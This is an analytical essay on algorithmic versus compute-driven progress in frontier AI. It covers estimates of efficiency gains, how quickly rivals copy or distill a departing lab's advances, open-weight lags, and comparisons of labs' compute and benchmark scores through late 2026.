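The eight-month figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study by Epoch AI and MIT researchers. They fitted an equation to about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, amount of training data and year to predict how well it guesses the next word of a standard text. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over nine years, that is a gain of about 22,000 times. The equation can't separate better training data from better use of the same data.

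Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed for a given result halves every six months. He gave no data, though he sees one lab's results from the inside. He described the gain as the product of many discoveries, often worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. If each were worth 1.2 times, a fourfold gain would take about eight discoveries a year.

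Both figures could be far off, even though they are close to each other. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the equation assumes every lab has the same methods in any one year, which rules out the secrets a departing lab would take with it. This assumption can also distort the estimated rate of progress. If labs with better methods use less data, the equation underestimates the value of data and attributes the difference to the passage of time. Controlled experiments found that data mattered about nine times as much as the equation implied, so as a first approximation, progress could be nine times slower, with a halving time of around six years. Whitfill warns that the studies differ in other ways, and the error would go the other way if the labs with the best methods also used the most data.

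In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to look for the gains. They removed improvements from a modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over the LSTM, the older network design that the Transformer replaced, but the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold advantage, so some of their effects overlapped.

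The Transformer was different because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extended to the compute of 2023 models, the trend implies a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla correction of 2022, in which DeepMind showed that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little data, added a 3.7-fold gain, and everything else the researchers counted added 2.6-fold. Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, with the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounting for 88% of the doublings. But this estimate relies on extrapolating the experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute, an extrapolation that Epoch AI's newsletter calls heroic.

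If Gundlach and colleagues are right, measured progress can continue without new ideas. They calculate that, as compute grew, a fixed Transformer design would appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A lab's withdrawal wouldn't interrupt such gains, because its rivals would still be buying chips.

Better data explains more of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over that period, better data was equivalent to 12.0 times the compute, and better model design to only 3.7 times. They suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think model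 research mattered mainly because it let labs train at much larger scale without the run breaking down, a benefit that is mostly missed when progress is measured in saved compute.

A year earlier, Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made a similar case, based on the effort labs were putting into data. But Millidge saw signs that real changes in method, including reinforcement learning and DeepSeek's MLA, were becoming more important again.

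Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, sorted other people's findings into categories rather than collecting new data. He concludes that the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improved by less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small modern model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 but costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He roughly guesses that this 600-fold saving is the product of a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from tuning.

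He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a lab gets 60% of its chips' rated speed, buys more chips, drops to 40% because the connections between them can't keep up, and then gets back to 60%. Amodei might call the repair a 1.5-fold gain in methods, but an outsider who has already counted the new chips would see no gain. That is a fair objection to the forecast, but the skill is still valuable because a rival without it would be stuck at 40%.

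Converted to the same unit, the estimates range from under four months to more than two and a half years, largely because they cover different things.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for the compute needed to halve | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's newsletter, best guess | 10× | 3.6 months | All training, including reinforcement learning; 80% interval of 2× to 50× |
| Amodei, guess | 4× | 6 months | The cost of a given level of capability, seen from inside a lab |
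| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× | 8.4 months | Predicting text, with data improvements included |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 11 months | Model design and training methods, extrapolated from small experiments |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | 18 months | Public designs and public data, at small scale |
| Byrnes | 1.3× | 32 months | The core learning algorithm only |

### What the dispute means for rivals

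If most of the gains come from public ideas such as the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, every remaining lab already has those ideas, and little is lost when one lab leaves.

The loss is larger if the gains come from many small secrets that would eventually have spread. If rivals improve fourfold a year, Amodei's figure, and a quarter of that progress, counted in doublings, came from discoveries that only the departing lab would have made, then without it they would improve 2.8-fold a year. After a year, they would need about 41% more compute to reach the same result. That estimate is probably too high. Many of the secrets would have stayed secret, rivals would eventually have found others themselves, and the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues measured means a lab missing one trick often gets part of the benefit from another.

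A more direct way to value a lab's secrets is to compare what different companies get out of the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) does this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explains each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, using the model's training compute, release period and developer. For the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. Company methods mattered far more for small models, where some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others.

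The coefficients in Mertens and colleagues' study imply that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each got roughly 6 to 13 times as much out of their compute as small developers did. The four differed from one another by only about a factor of two, less than a leading lab gains from a year of buying chips. These numbers are uncertain. The big labs don't publish their training compute, so the study relied on one website's estimates, and for three of the four companies the standard error is nearly as large as the effect. The study also found that two models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, so knowing which company trained a model tells you little about how efficiently it was trained.

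The studies suggest that losing one lab's methods would not have slowed its rivals much between 2018 and 2023. They are a weaker guide to late 2026 because nearly all of them measure the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the compute in that first stage. The general idea spread quickly, as R1 showed, but the practice tasks and the ways of grading them are much easier to keep secret. A departing lab's unpublished knowledge may therefore be worth more now than these studies imply.

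There is also a small chance that the lab would have invented the next Transformer, and losing an idea that large could set the field back far more than losing any collection of small tricks. Nobody can know this in advance. Gundlach and colleagues point out that such an idea may look unimpressive in small experiments, so a lab needs a lot of compute just to recognize it. Only a handful of labs have that much, so closing one would reduce the search for large ideas by a larger fraction than its share of the world's AI researchers.

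### When the models do the research

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, but that figure counts only lines of code, so it is a poor measure of Claude's share of the research. Engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity.

The models are best at carrying out work that somebody else has defined. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic cautions that these aren't speedups of real training runs.

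In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best possible ones, using about $18,000 of compute. Two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview for the next step at 129 moments where a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. So a team that lost access to Claude would mainly write code and run experiments more slowly, and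 would keep most of its judgment.

The largest rivals could make up most of that speed with their own models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists September 2026 scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Claude was ahead on software engineering, 167 to 164. OpenAI's programmers also seem to be getting real help from AI. On the company's Codex project, the share of working days on which contributors merged very-high-effort code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year. If Claude disappeared, OpenAI's researchers would hardly notice, while a small lab or university group that had built its work around Claude might lose weeks switching to another model.

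If a lab pauses but keeps selling its models, these customers don't have to switch. Its terms may forbid competitors from using its products to build their own models, but everyone else can keep using them for research, and rivals can still learn something from how the models behave. The benefit shrinks as other companies' models improve. A competitor's next release might eliminate a three-point lead in software engineering, and after that most researchers would lose little if the paused lab stopped selling.

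Withholding released models takes that help away at once, but withholding unreleased ones makes less difference. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview before anyone outside the company could, so if Anthropic had withdrawn at that point, rivals would have lost nothing they already had. The loss would have been the research Anthropic was about to do with it, including work on the next model, which would have sped up work on the one after that. A paused lab could still use an unreleased model for alignment research and publish the results, so rivals would benefit from a model they had never been able to use.

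## How fast rivals reproduce another lab's advances

When an AI lab shows that something new is possible, a competitor has usually done much the same within three to nine months. Rivals would therefore probably match a departing lab's last model fairly soon. But their speed at copying is weaker evidence than it seems about whether they could replace the discoveries the lab would have made next.

### Routes from one lab to another

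Rivals learn about a lab's advances from published papers and from its researchers, who talk to friends at other labs and sometimes change jobs. They can also study the lab's products by reading a model's documentation, timing its answers and examining its mistakes. A rival can train its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. It may also discover the same thing independently, because it works on the same problems with similar tools.

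| Route | If the lab stops training but keeps its products and staff | If the lab shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Old ones stay public, and new ones are mostly about alignment | Old ones stay public, and no new ones appear |
| Hints in products | Rivals can still study the existing models, but see no new ones | Closes, apart from what rivals have already recorded |
| Conversation | Continues, with less news to pass on | Probably widens, because former staff have less reason to be discreet |
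| Hired staff | Widens a little, if people who want to build new models leave | Widens a lot |
| Independent discovery | Stays open | Stays open |
| Distillation | Stays open, but the model ages | Closes, unless the lab sells or publishes its model weights |

A shutdown would increase rivals' access to a lab's methods most through hiring. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees to take code or documents, or to pass on specific secrets, but it can hardly stop them from using what they remember about failed experiments.

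Meta's recent history gives a rough idea of how long a lab takes to turn the knowledge of new hires into a product. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in the spring of 2025, Meta hired dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other labs that summer. It released a new model, Muse Spark, about nine months later, on April 8, 2026. Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, level with a Claude model released two months earlier. Meta also had around a million H100-equivalents of compute, so this result can't be attributed to the new staff alone.

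### Three advances and their imitators

OpenAI released an early version of o1 on September 12, 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. Scores kept rising both as OpenAI trained the model for longer and as it gave the model more time to think. OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought hidden, partly for competitive advantage, and didn't explain how it had rewarded the model.

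DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, on January 20, 2025. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard high-school mathematics exam, against 79.2% for o1. To train it, DeepSeek gave a model problems with checkable answers, sampled 16 attempts at each, and rewarded the attempts that were correct and properly formatted (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The first version trained this way improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME.

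Despite OpenAI's hints, DeepSeek had to search for a training method that worked. It tried grading each step of the reasoning separately, and it tried searching through partial answers, much as a chess program searches through moves. Neither worked well enough at scale. Its early experiments on small models also failed, and the gains appeared only after it moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

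On the other hand, DeepSeek already had the training method behind R1 by September, having published it as GRPO early in 2024. It may also have had accidental help, because the web pages it trained on contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To see whether the method depended on such help, Guo and colleagues applied it to a small mathematics model from August 2024, before o1 came out. That model reached 22.3% on the AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version, so the method works without o1's reasoning to imitate.

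A well-equipped lab may need far less than 130 days. Epoch AI's Anson Ho has heard a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The rumor does at least show that such news travels between labs.

The academics who copied AlphaFold 2 had less information. In November 2020 DeepMind showed that the program could predict the shapes of proteins far more accurately than any other. It outlined the design in a short talk but released neither the code nor a full description. GeekWire reports that Minkyung Baek, in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, then began work on a similar approach with her colleagues. They knew the broad design, including its use of attention, the Transformer's central mechanism, but not the exact network or how DeepMind had trained it. Baek, Baker and colleagues (2021) say in *Accurate prediction of protein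 structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* that they tried a wide variety of designs "in the absence of a published method".

They posted their program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021, within seven months of DeepMind's demonstration. The journal version appeared on July 15, the same day as DeepMind's own paper. According to UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the team had "largely recreated" AlphaFold 2's performance. RoseTTAFold was still less accurate, with an average score that Ho puts at about 80%, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. But the team trained it on 64 GPUs for four weeks, which Ho estimates at about half of AlphaFold 2's training compute.

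In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws without human help, and gave only selected organizations access. Rivals could read about the results but presumably couldn't collect many of the model's answers. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). By late September Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) were describing it as having similar strengths, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They published this on Anthropic's website, so the comparison comes from the company whose lead was shrinking.

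That is a delay of about four months, although GLM-5.3 may not have caught up completely. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Z.ai could also learn from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling in April. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. OpenAI couldn't have trained GPT-5.5 in the short time after Anthropic's announcement, so the two labs almost certainly reached this level independently. If Anthropic had left the frontier that March, Z.ai would still have seen a few weeks later that this level was possible.

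### How distillation works

In the original form of distillation, the smaller model learns to match the probabilities that the larger model, its teacher, gives to every possible next word. Companies usually sell only a model's answers, so a competitor works from those:

1. It collects questions in the subjects where it wants its model to improve.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if the teacher shows it.
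3. It throws out answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, which has already learned from ordinary text, to produce the remaining answers word by word.

DeepSeek did this with its own R1 as the teacher. It generated 800,000 examples, about 4 billion tokens (words or parts of words) by Ho's estimate, and used them to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family. It didn't then train the smaller models with reinforcement learning, which would probably have raised their scores further.

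| Model | MATH (competition problems) | AIME 2024 (harder problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter copy | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter copy | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter copy | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't a reasoning model | 78.3% | 16.0% | 65.0% |

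The copies came closer to R1 in mathematics than in science. The 32-billion-parameter copy was within 3 points of R1 on MATH but more than 9 points behind on GPQA. The smallest copy beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MATH but did little better on GPQA than guessing, which would score 25%. This is probably because MATH mostly requires a way of working through problems, which a model can learn from examples, while GPQA also requires knowing many facts. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which give it more room than the copies to store those facts.

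The 3-point gap on MATH makes the 32-billion-parameter copy look better than it is, because both models are close to the maximum score. The copy gets 5.7% of the problems wrong, about twice R1's 2.7%. On the harder AIME problems, it is 7 points behind. So the difference between narrow and broad ability is modest for the largest copy and becomes obvious only in the smaller ones.

Distillation also worked better than reinforcement learning alone on the same starting model. Guo and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, without showing it any of R1's answers. It scored 47.0% on the AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, well below the version distilled from R1. They conclude that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond what models can already do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

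Competitors can collect far more data than DeepSeek used to make its R1 copies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Ho estimates that MiniMax could have gathered 100 billion tokens from the 10 million or more exchanges it allegedly had with Claude, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the copies. He guesses that distillation could reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of broad ability severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

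If Anthropic shut down, companies that train their models on Claude's answers would have only the answers they had already saved. They could switch to answers from OpenAI's or Google's models. OpenAI and Google would lose less, because their own models are about as good as Claude and their answers are equally useful for training. If Anthropic published Claude's weights before closing, learning from Claude would become much easier, because anyone could generate unlimited answers and see the full probabilities Claude assigns to each possible next token.

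### The gap in late 2026

Open-weight models offer the best ongoing measure of how quickly companies behind the frontier catch up. Their developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have far fewer chips than the leading American labs. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on an index of many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, and the best closed model that day was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier.

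Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several, including a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* (Ihle et al., 2026) uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

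| What the test covers | How far open models were behind | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of many tests | 3 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| The same, American open models only | 6 months | December 2026 | Raschka |
| Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 | Barry |
| Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | September 2026 | Mozilla |
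| Index of many tests, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | Spring 2026 | Ihle and colleagues |
| Benchmarks with private questions | 8–10 months | Spring 2026 | Ihle and colleagues |

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that some developers train their models on the public questions or very similar ones. Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap on real work is larger still, because the big closed labs have more varied data and more feedback from paying customers. But they point out that some outside companies run open models badly, which would lower those models' scores on private tests. A range of three to ten months covers all of these results, and I put most weight on the middle.

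A departing lab's closest rivals would need less time than this. OpenAI's best model was already about level with Anthropic's in September, so OpenAI had little to catch up on. The open-weight gap is a better guide to how long second-tier labs would take if they had to replace the departing lab themselves.

### Why the cases make copying look easy

Outsiders hear about the copies that succeed. A lab that spends a year failing to match a competitor's training method rarely tells anyone, and if an advance stays secret, outsiders don't know there was anything to copy. Suppose rivals copy four of ten advances in five months each and take two years over each of the other six. Someone who sees only the four quick copies will conclude that copying takes five months, when the average for all ten is more than sixteen.

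These delays also measure the time between releases rather than the time it took to copy. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 well before announcing it, so the gap between discovery and reproduction was longer than 130 days. The error goes the other way for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out. Ho assumes a training run might take three months, so Moonshot had probably started before it saw the model it went on to match. The two companies were working in parallel, and the score gap measures how far apart they were, not how long it takes to copy a competitor.

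Knowing that something works helps a lot by itself. Ho calls this a "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. For a lab, this knowledge mostly helps in choosing what to work on. If five approaches are plausible and each takes two months to test, a lab that tries them in random order needs six months on average to find the one that works, while a lab that knows which one succeeded elsewhere needs two. However, Landy had been close to four minutes for more than a year, and DeepSeek already had GRPO, so the short delays are partly due to how little each had left to do.

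A lab that withdraws stops showing rivals which new methods work. Rivals can still use what it has already shown, such as the fact that reasoning models work. But if OpenAI had closed in August 2024 without announcing o1, DeepSeek would have had to decide without that evidence whether long reasoning was worth a large investment. Another lab might have provided the evidence within a few months, or it might have taken much longer.

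### Catching up and replacing future discoveries

Copying can help rivals catch up with the departing lab's last model, but it can't replace the discoveries the lab would have made next. Rivals would have to make those themselves, because the lab would leave before producing anything to copy.

Suppose four equal labs each make three useful discoveries a year, all different, and every discovery reaches the other labs within four months. Each lab then has twelve new discoveries a year to build on. If one lab closes, the other three will have all its discoveries within four months. After that, they have nine new discoveries a year to build on, a quarter fewer than before. If they would soon have made two of the missing three themselves, the loss is one in twelve.

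The evidence of fast copying means that rivals would soon match a departed lab's last model. It also means that they had been gaining from the lab's research and would lose that benefit when it closed, whereas they would lose nothing if its discoveries would have stayed secret. The evidence that two labs often make the same discovery at about the same time, as OpenAI and Anthropic apparently did in April 2026, better supports the view that rivals would fill the gap.

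Companies further back depend most on having someone to follow. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new kinds of work possible. If the leader left, the measured gap would shrink at once, even if no follower had improved. On Raschka's index, the models at the front in early December were Anthropic's, and without them Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would be closer to the top with the same score. Moonshot could still follow OpenAI and Google as long as they kept releasing better models, but if they stopped too, it would have to find the next advance itself.

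The number of future discoveries the field loses also depends on what the lab's researchers do next. After a shutdown, many would join other labs and continue their planned research, so some of the discoveries would still be made, a few months late. If a pause moved them to alignment and product work instead, nobody would continue that research. Rivals could therefore lose more future discoveries from a pause than from a shutdown, even though during a pause they could still study and copy the models the lab had already released.

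## Evidence from labs rich in chips and labs rich in ideas

If chips limit progress, the labs with the most chips should have the best models, whereas a talented lab with few chips should be able to keep up if ideas are the limit. In late 2026 the three labs with the most compute held the top three places on a leading index of AI models, which suggests that chips matter a great deal. But Meta was well behind Anthropic despite having nearly as much compute, so chips alone weren't enough.

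### Compute and scores in late 2026

The scores below come from version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this version on October 27, and some of the scores come from two of its November updates, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates from almost a year earlier.

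| Lab | Compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Best score on version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 62 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 60 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | First place, above 62 (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 44 (Muse Wonder); at most 50 (Muse Wonder Full) |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | At most 50 (Grok) |
| Moonshot | Unknown, but much less | 46 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
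| Z.ai | Unknown, but much less | 32 (GLM-5.3) |

The limits of 50 come from the October ranking, in which OpenAI and Anthropic held the first five places and a Google model was sixth with 50.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of tests. On October 23, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi had scored 55 on the version of the tests before version 5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53. Anyone comparing labs that day could have concluded that Moonshot had overtaken OpenAI with far fewer chips. Four days later, version 5 put Kimi at 46 and GPT-6 Astra at 57. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had also beaten GPT-6 Astra on the old version, with 56, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026).

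Version 5 gets 60% of its score from tests with private questions or answers, so it is harder for a company to train for. But it also tests different skills. Kimi scored 34% on a new test of scientific work, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, Kimi beat every other model. Moonshot may have put its limited compute into coding.

### Meta

Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 10% of the world's AI compute and more than OpenAI rented. It used much of its compute to choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI cites outside estimates from mid-2025 that recommendations and frontier AI each used about half of Meta's compute.

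Meta's leaders seem to have decided that the company was short of people. After Llama 4 disappointed, Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg recruited researchers himself, with enormous pay offers. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared the group that included its most expensive new hires.

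Meta's models improved. Muse Spark 1.3, the fourth Muse Spark model in five months, ranked third in September 2026 on the Intelligence Index then in use, behind two Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026).

It is hard to say how much these researchers and the extra chips each contributed to Meta's recovery, because they arrived at about the same time. Meta's models were disappointing before the hires even though it had plenty of chips, which looks like evidence for the ideas view. But Zuckerberg had also promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute", and Epoch AI thinks Meta may have moved a good deal of its capacity to frontier work in late 2025. Even with the new researchers and more chips, Muse Wonder scored two points below Kimi on version 5.

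Amazon may be a similar case. It published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, 175 days after a closed model first reached Ergo's score. Raschka puts this lag at only 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but it rents many of them to customers, and outsiders don't know how much compute its own model researchers get.

### xAI

xAI built data centers faster than almost anyone, but it got less from them than it hoped. Epoch AI's Anson Ho suspects that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were weak for the amount of compute that went into training them.

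While Meta was hiring, xAI was losing senior people. About half of its twelve founders had left by the time SpaceX bought it in February 2026. Elon Musk reorganized the remaining staff into new teams that month, and in March he said xAI hadn't been built right the first time and was being rebuilt.

By August, Grok 4.6 was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and behind only Anthropic's models. It scored 23 points higher than Grok 4.3, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Three months earlier, SpaceX had rented Colossus 1, a large share of its older chips, to Anthropic. SpaceX was also expanding Colossus II, whose newer chips were better suited to training. It may have had more useful compute for Grok than before, but it evidently didn't need Colossus 1 to reach that level.

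Grok didn't stay at the frontier for long. SpaceXAI trained its next model, Grok 4.7, from a larger base model and with more reinforcement learning. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (SpaceXAI, 2026) reports a score of 38.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 did beat Claude on electrical engineering and legal work. A month later, Kimi scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, although the testers may have run the test differently.

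### Labs short of chips

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year to September 2025 and that Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. After paying for final training runs, MiniMax had about $109 million left for experiments and other research, Z.ai had $189 million, and OpenAI had $4.5 billion. At the same prices, OpenAI could run about 24 times as many experiments as Z.ai and 41 times as many as MiniMax.

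Ho argues that a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference. It could try to invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs, but each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that lab more than it helps the leaders. If a new method doubles everyone's training efficiency, for example, the leaders still have a tenfold advantage.

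A shortage of chips might make a lab more inventive, because the lab has to economize and loses less money when a risky idea fails in a small training run than in a huge one. But richer labs can test more ideas at large scale, and they gain more from methods like the Transformer. They can also pay researchers more. Ho puts junior researchers' salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

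Copying also has limits. A poorer lab that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models. Distillation helps the poorer labs most, but Ho doubts that it can close a tenfold gap.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best counterexample. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and guesses that OpenAI used about ten times as many for o1, which R1 matched in mathematics. But the o1 figure is speculative, and DeepSeek had the advantage of following OpenAI. Reasoning was also a new technique that brought much larger gains than most, so a lab that got it working could save an unusual amount of compute. Ho accepts that another breakthrough like this could let a poorer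 lab compete at the frontier.

### How far behind fewer chips should put a lab

A rough calculation helps to show whether labs with few chips are doing better than their compute would predict. Suppose two labs always have equally good methods, but one has less compute. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is 2.7-fold a year. If both labs improve at those rates, the useful compute of each grows 10.8-fold a year (4 × 2.7), and the poorer lab's lag is:

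months behind = 12 × log(compute gap) ÷ log(10.8)

A tenfold gap in compute puts the lab with less compute 11.6 months behind, but the gap between individual labs may be smaller. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that the United States has nine times China's AI compute, but that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That implies a lag of 6.3 months.

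Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have been about three to ten months behind the leading models. If the compute gap is 3.5-fold, that lag is roughly what we would expect from the difference in chips, without assuming that their developers' ideas are better or worse. If the gap is tenfold, they are doing better than we would expect, perhaps because they copy the leaders. These expectations depend on how fast methods improve. If methods didn't improve at all, a tenfold gap would mean a lag of about 20 months.

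Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention in July 2026 because it came close to the leading American models with comparatively little compute. But nobody outside Moonshot knows how many chips it has, and *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) reports allegations that Moonshot copied capabilities from American models and used export-controlled Nvidia chips. If the allegations are true, Kimi K3 is weaker evidence that good ideas can make up for a shortage of chips.

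Moonshot behaves as though it needs more chips. That same month, it was looking for more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to build Kimi K4, a much larger model than K3, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In November, it expected that losing all access to overseas computing would increase the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026).

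This forecast is the most direct evidence here that chips set a lab's pace, because Moonshot would keep the same researchers and lose only compute. But it comes from unnamed sources and describes something that hasn't happened. Its meaning also depends on how much of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Taking twice as long to release a model would be a proportional slowdown if the company lost half its chips, but much less than proportional if it lost nine-tenths. And if each model were twice the improvement, releasing them half as often wouldn't slow Moonshot's overall progress.

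### Anthropic and OpenAI

Among the leading labs, Anthropic is the strongest case for the ideas view. Its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025, yet by August 2026 its models held the first two places on the Intelligence Index.

The two companies were probably closer in research compute than in total compute. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute, but apparently only about a quarter of Anthropic's in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic used the same share for customers in 2025, it had about 890,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of that year (1.19 million × 0.75), compared with about 870,000 for OpenAI (1.74 million × 0.5).

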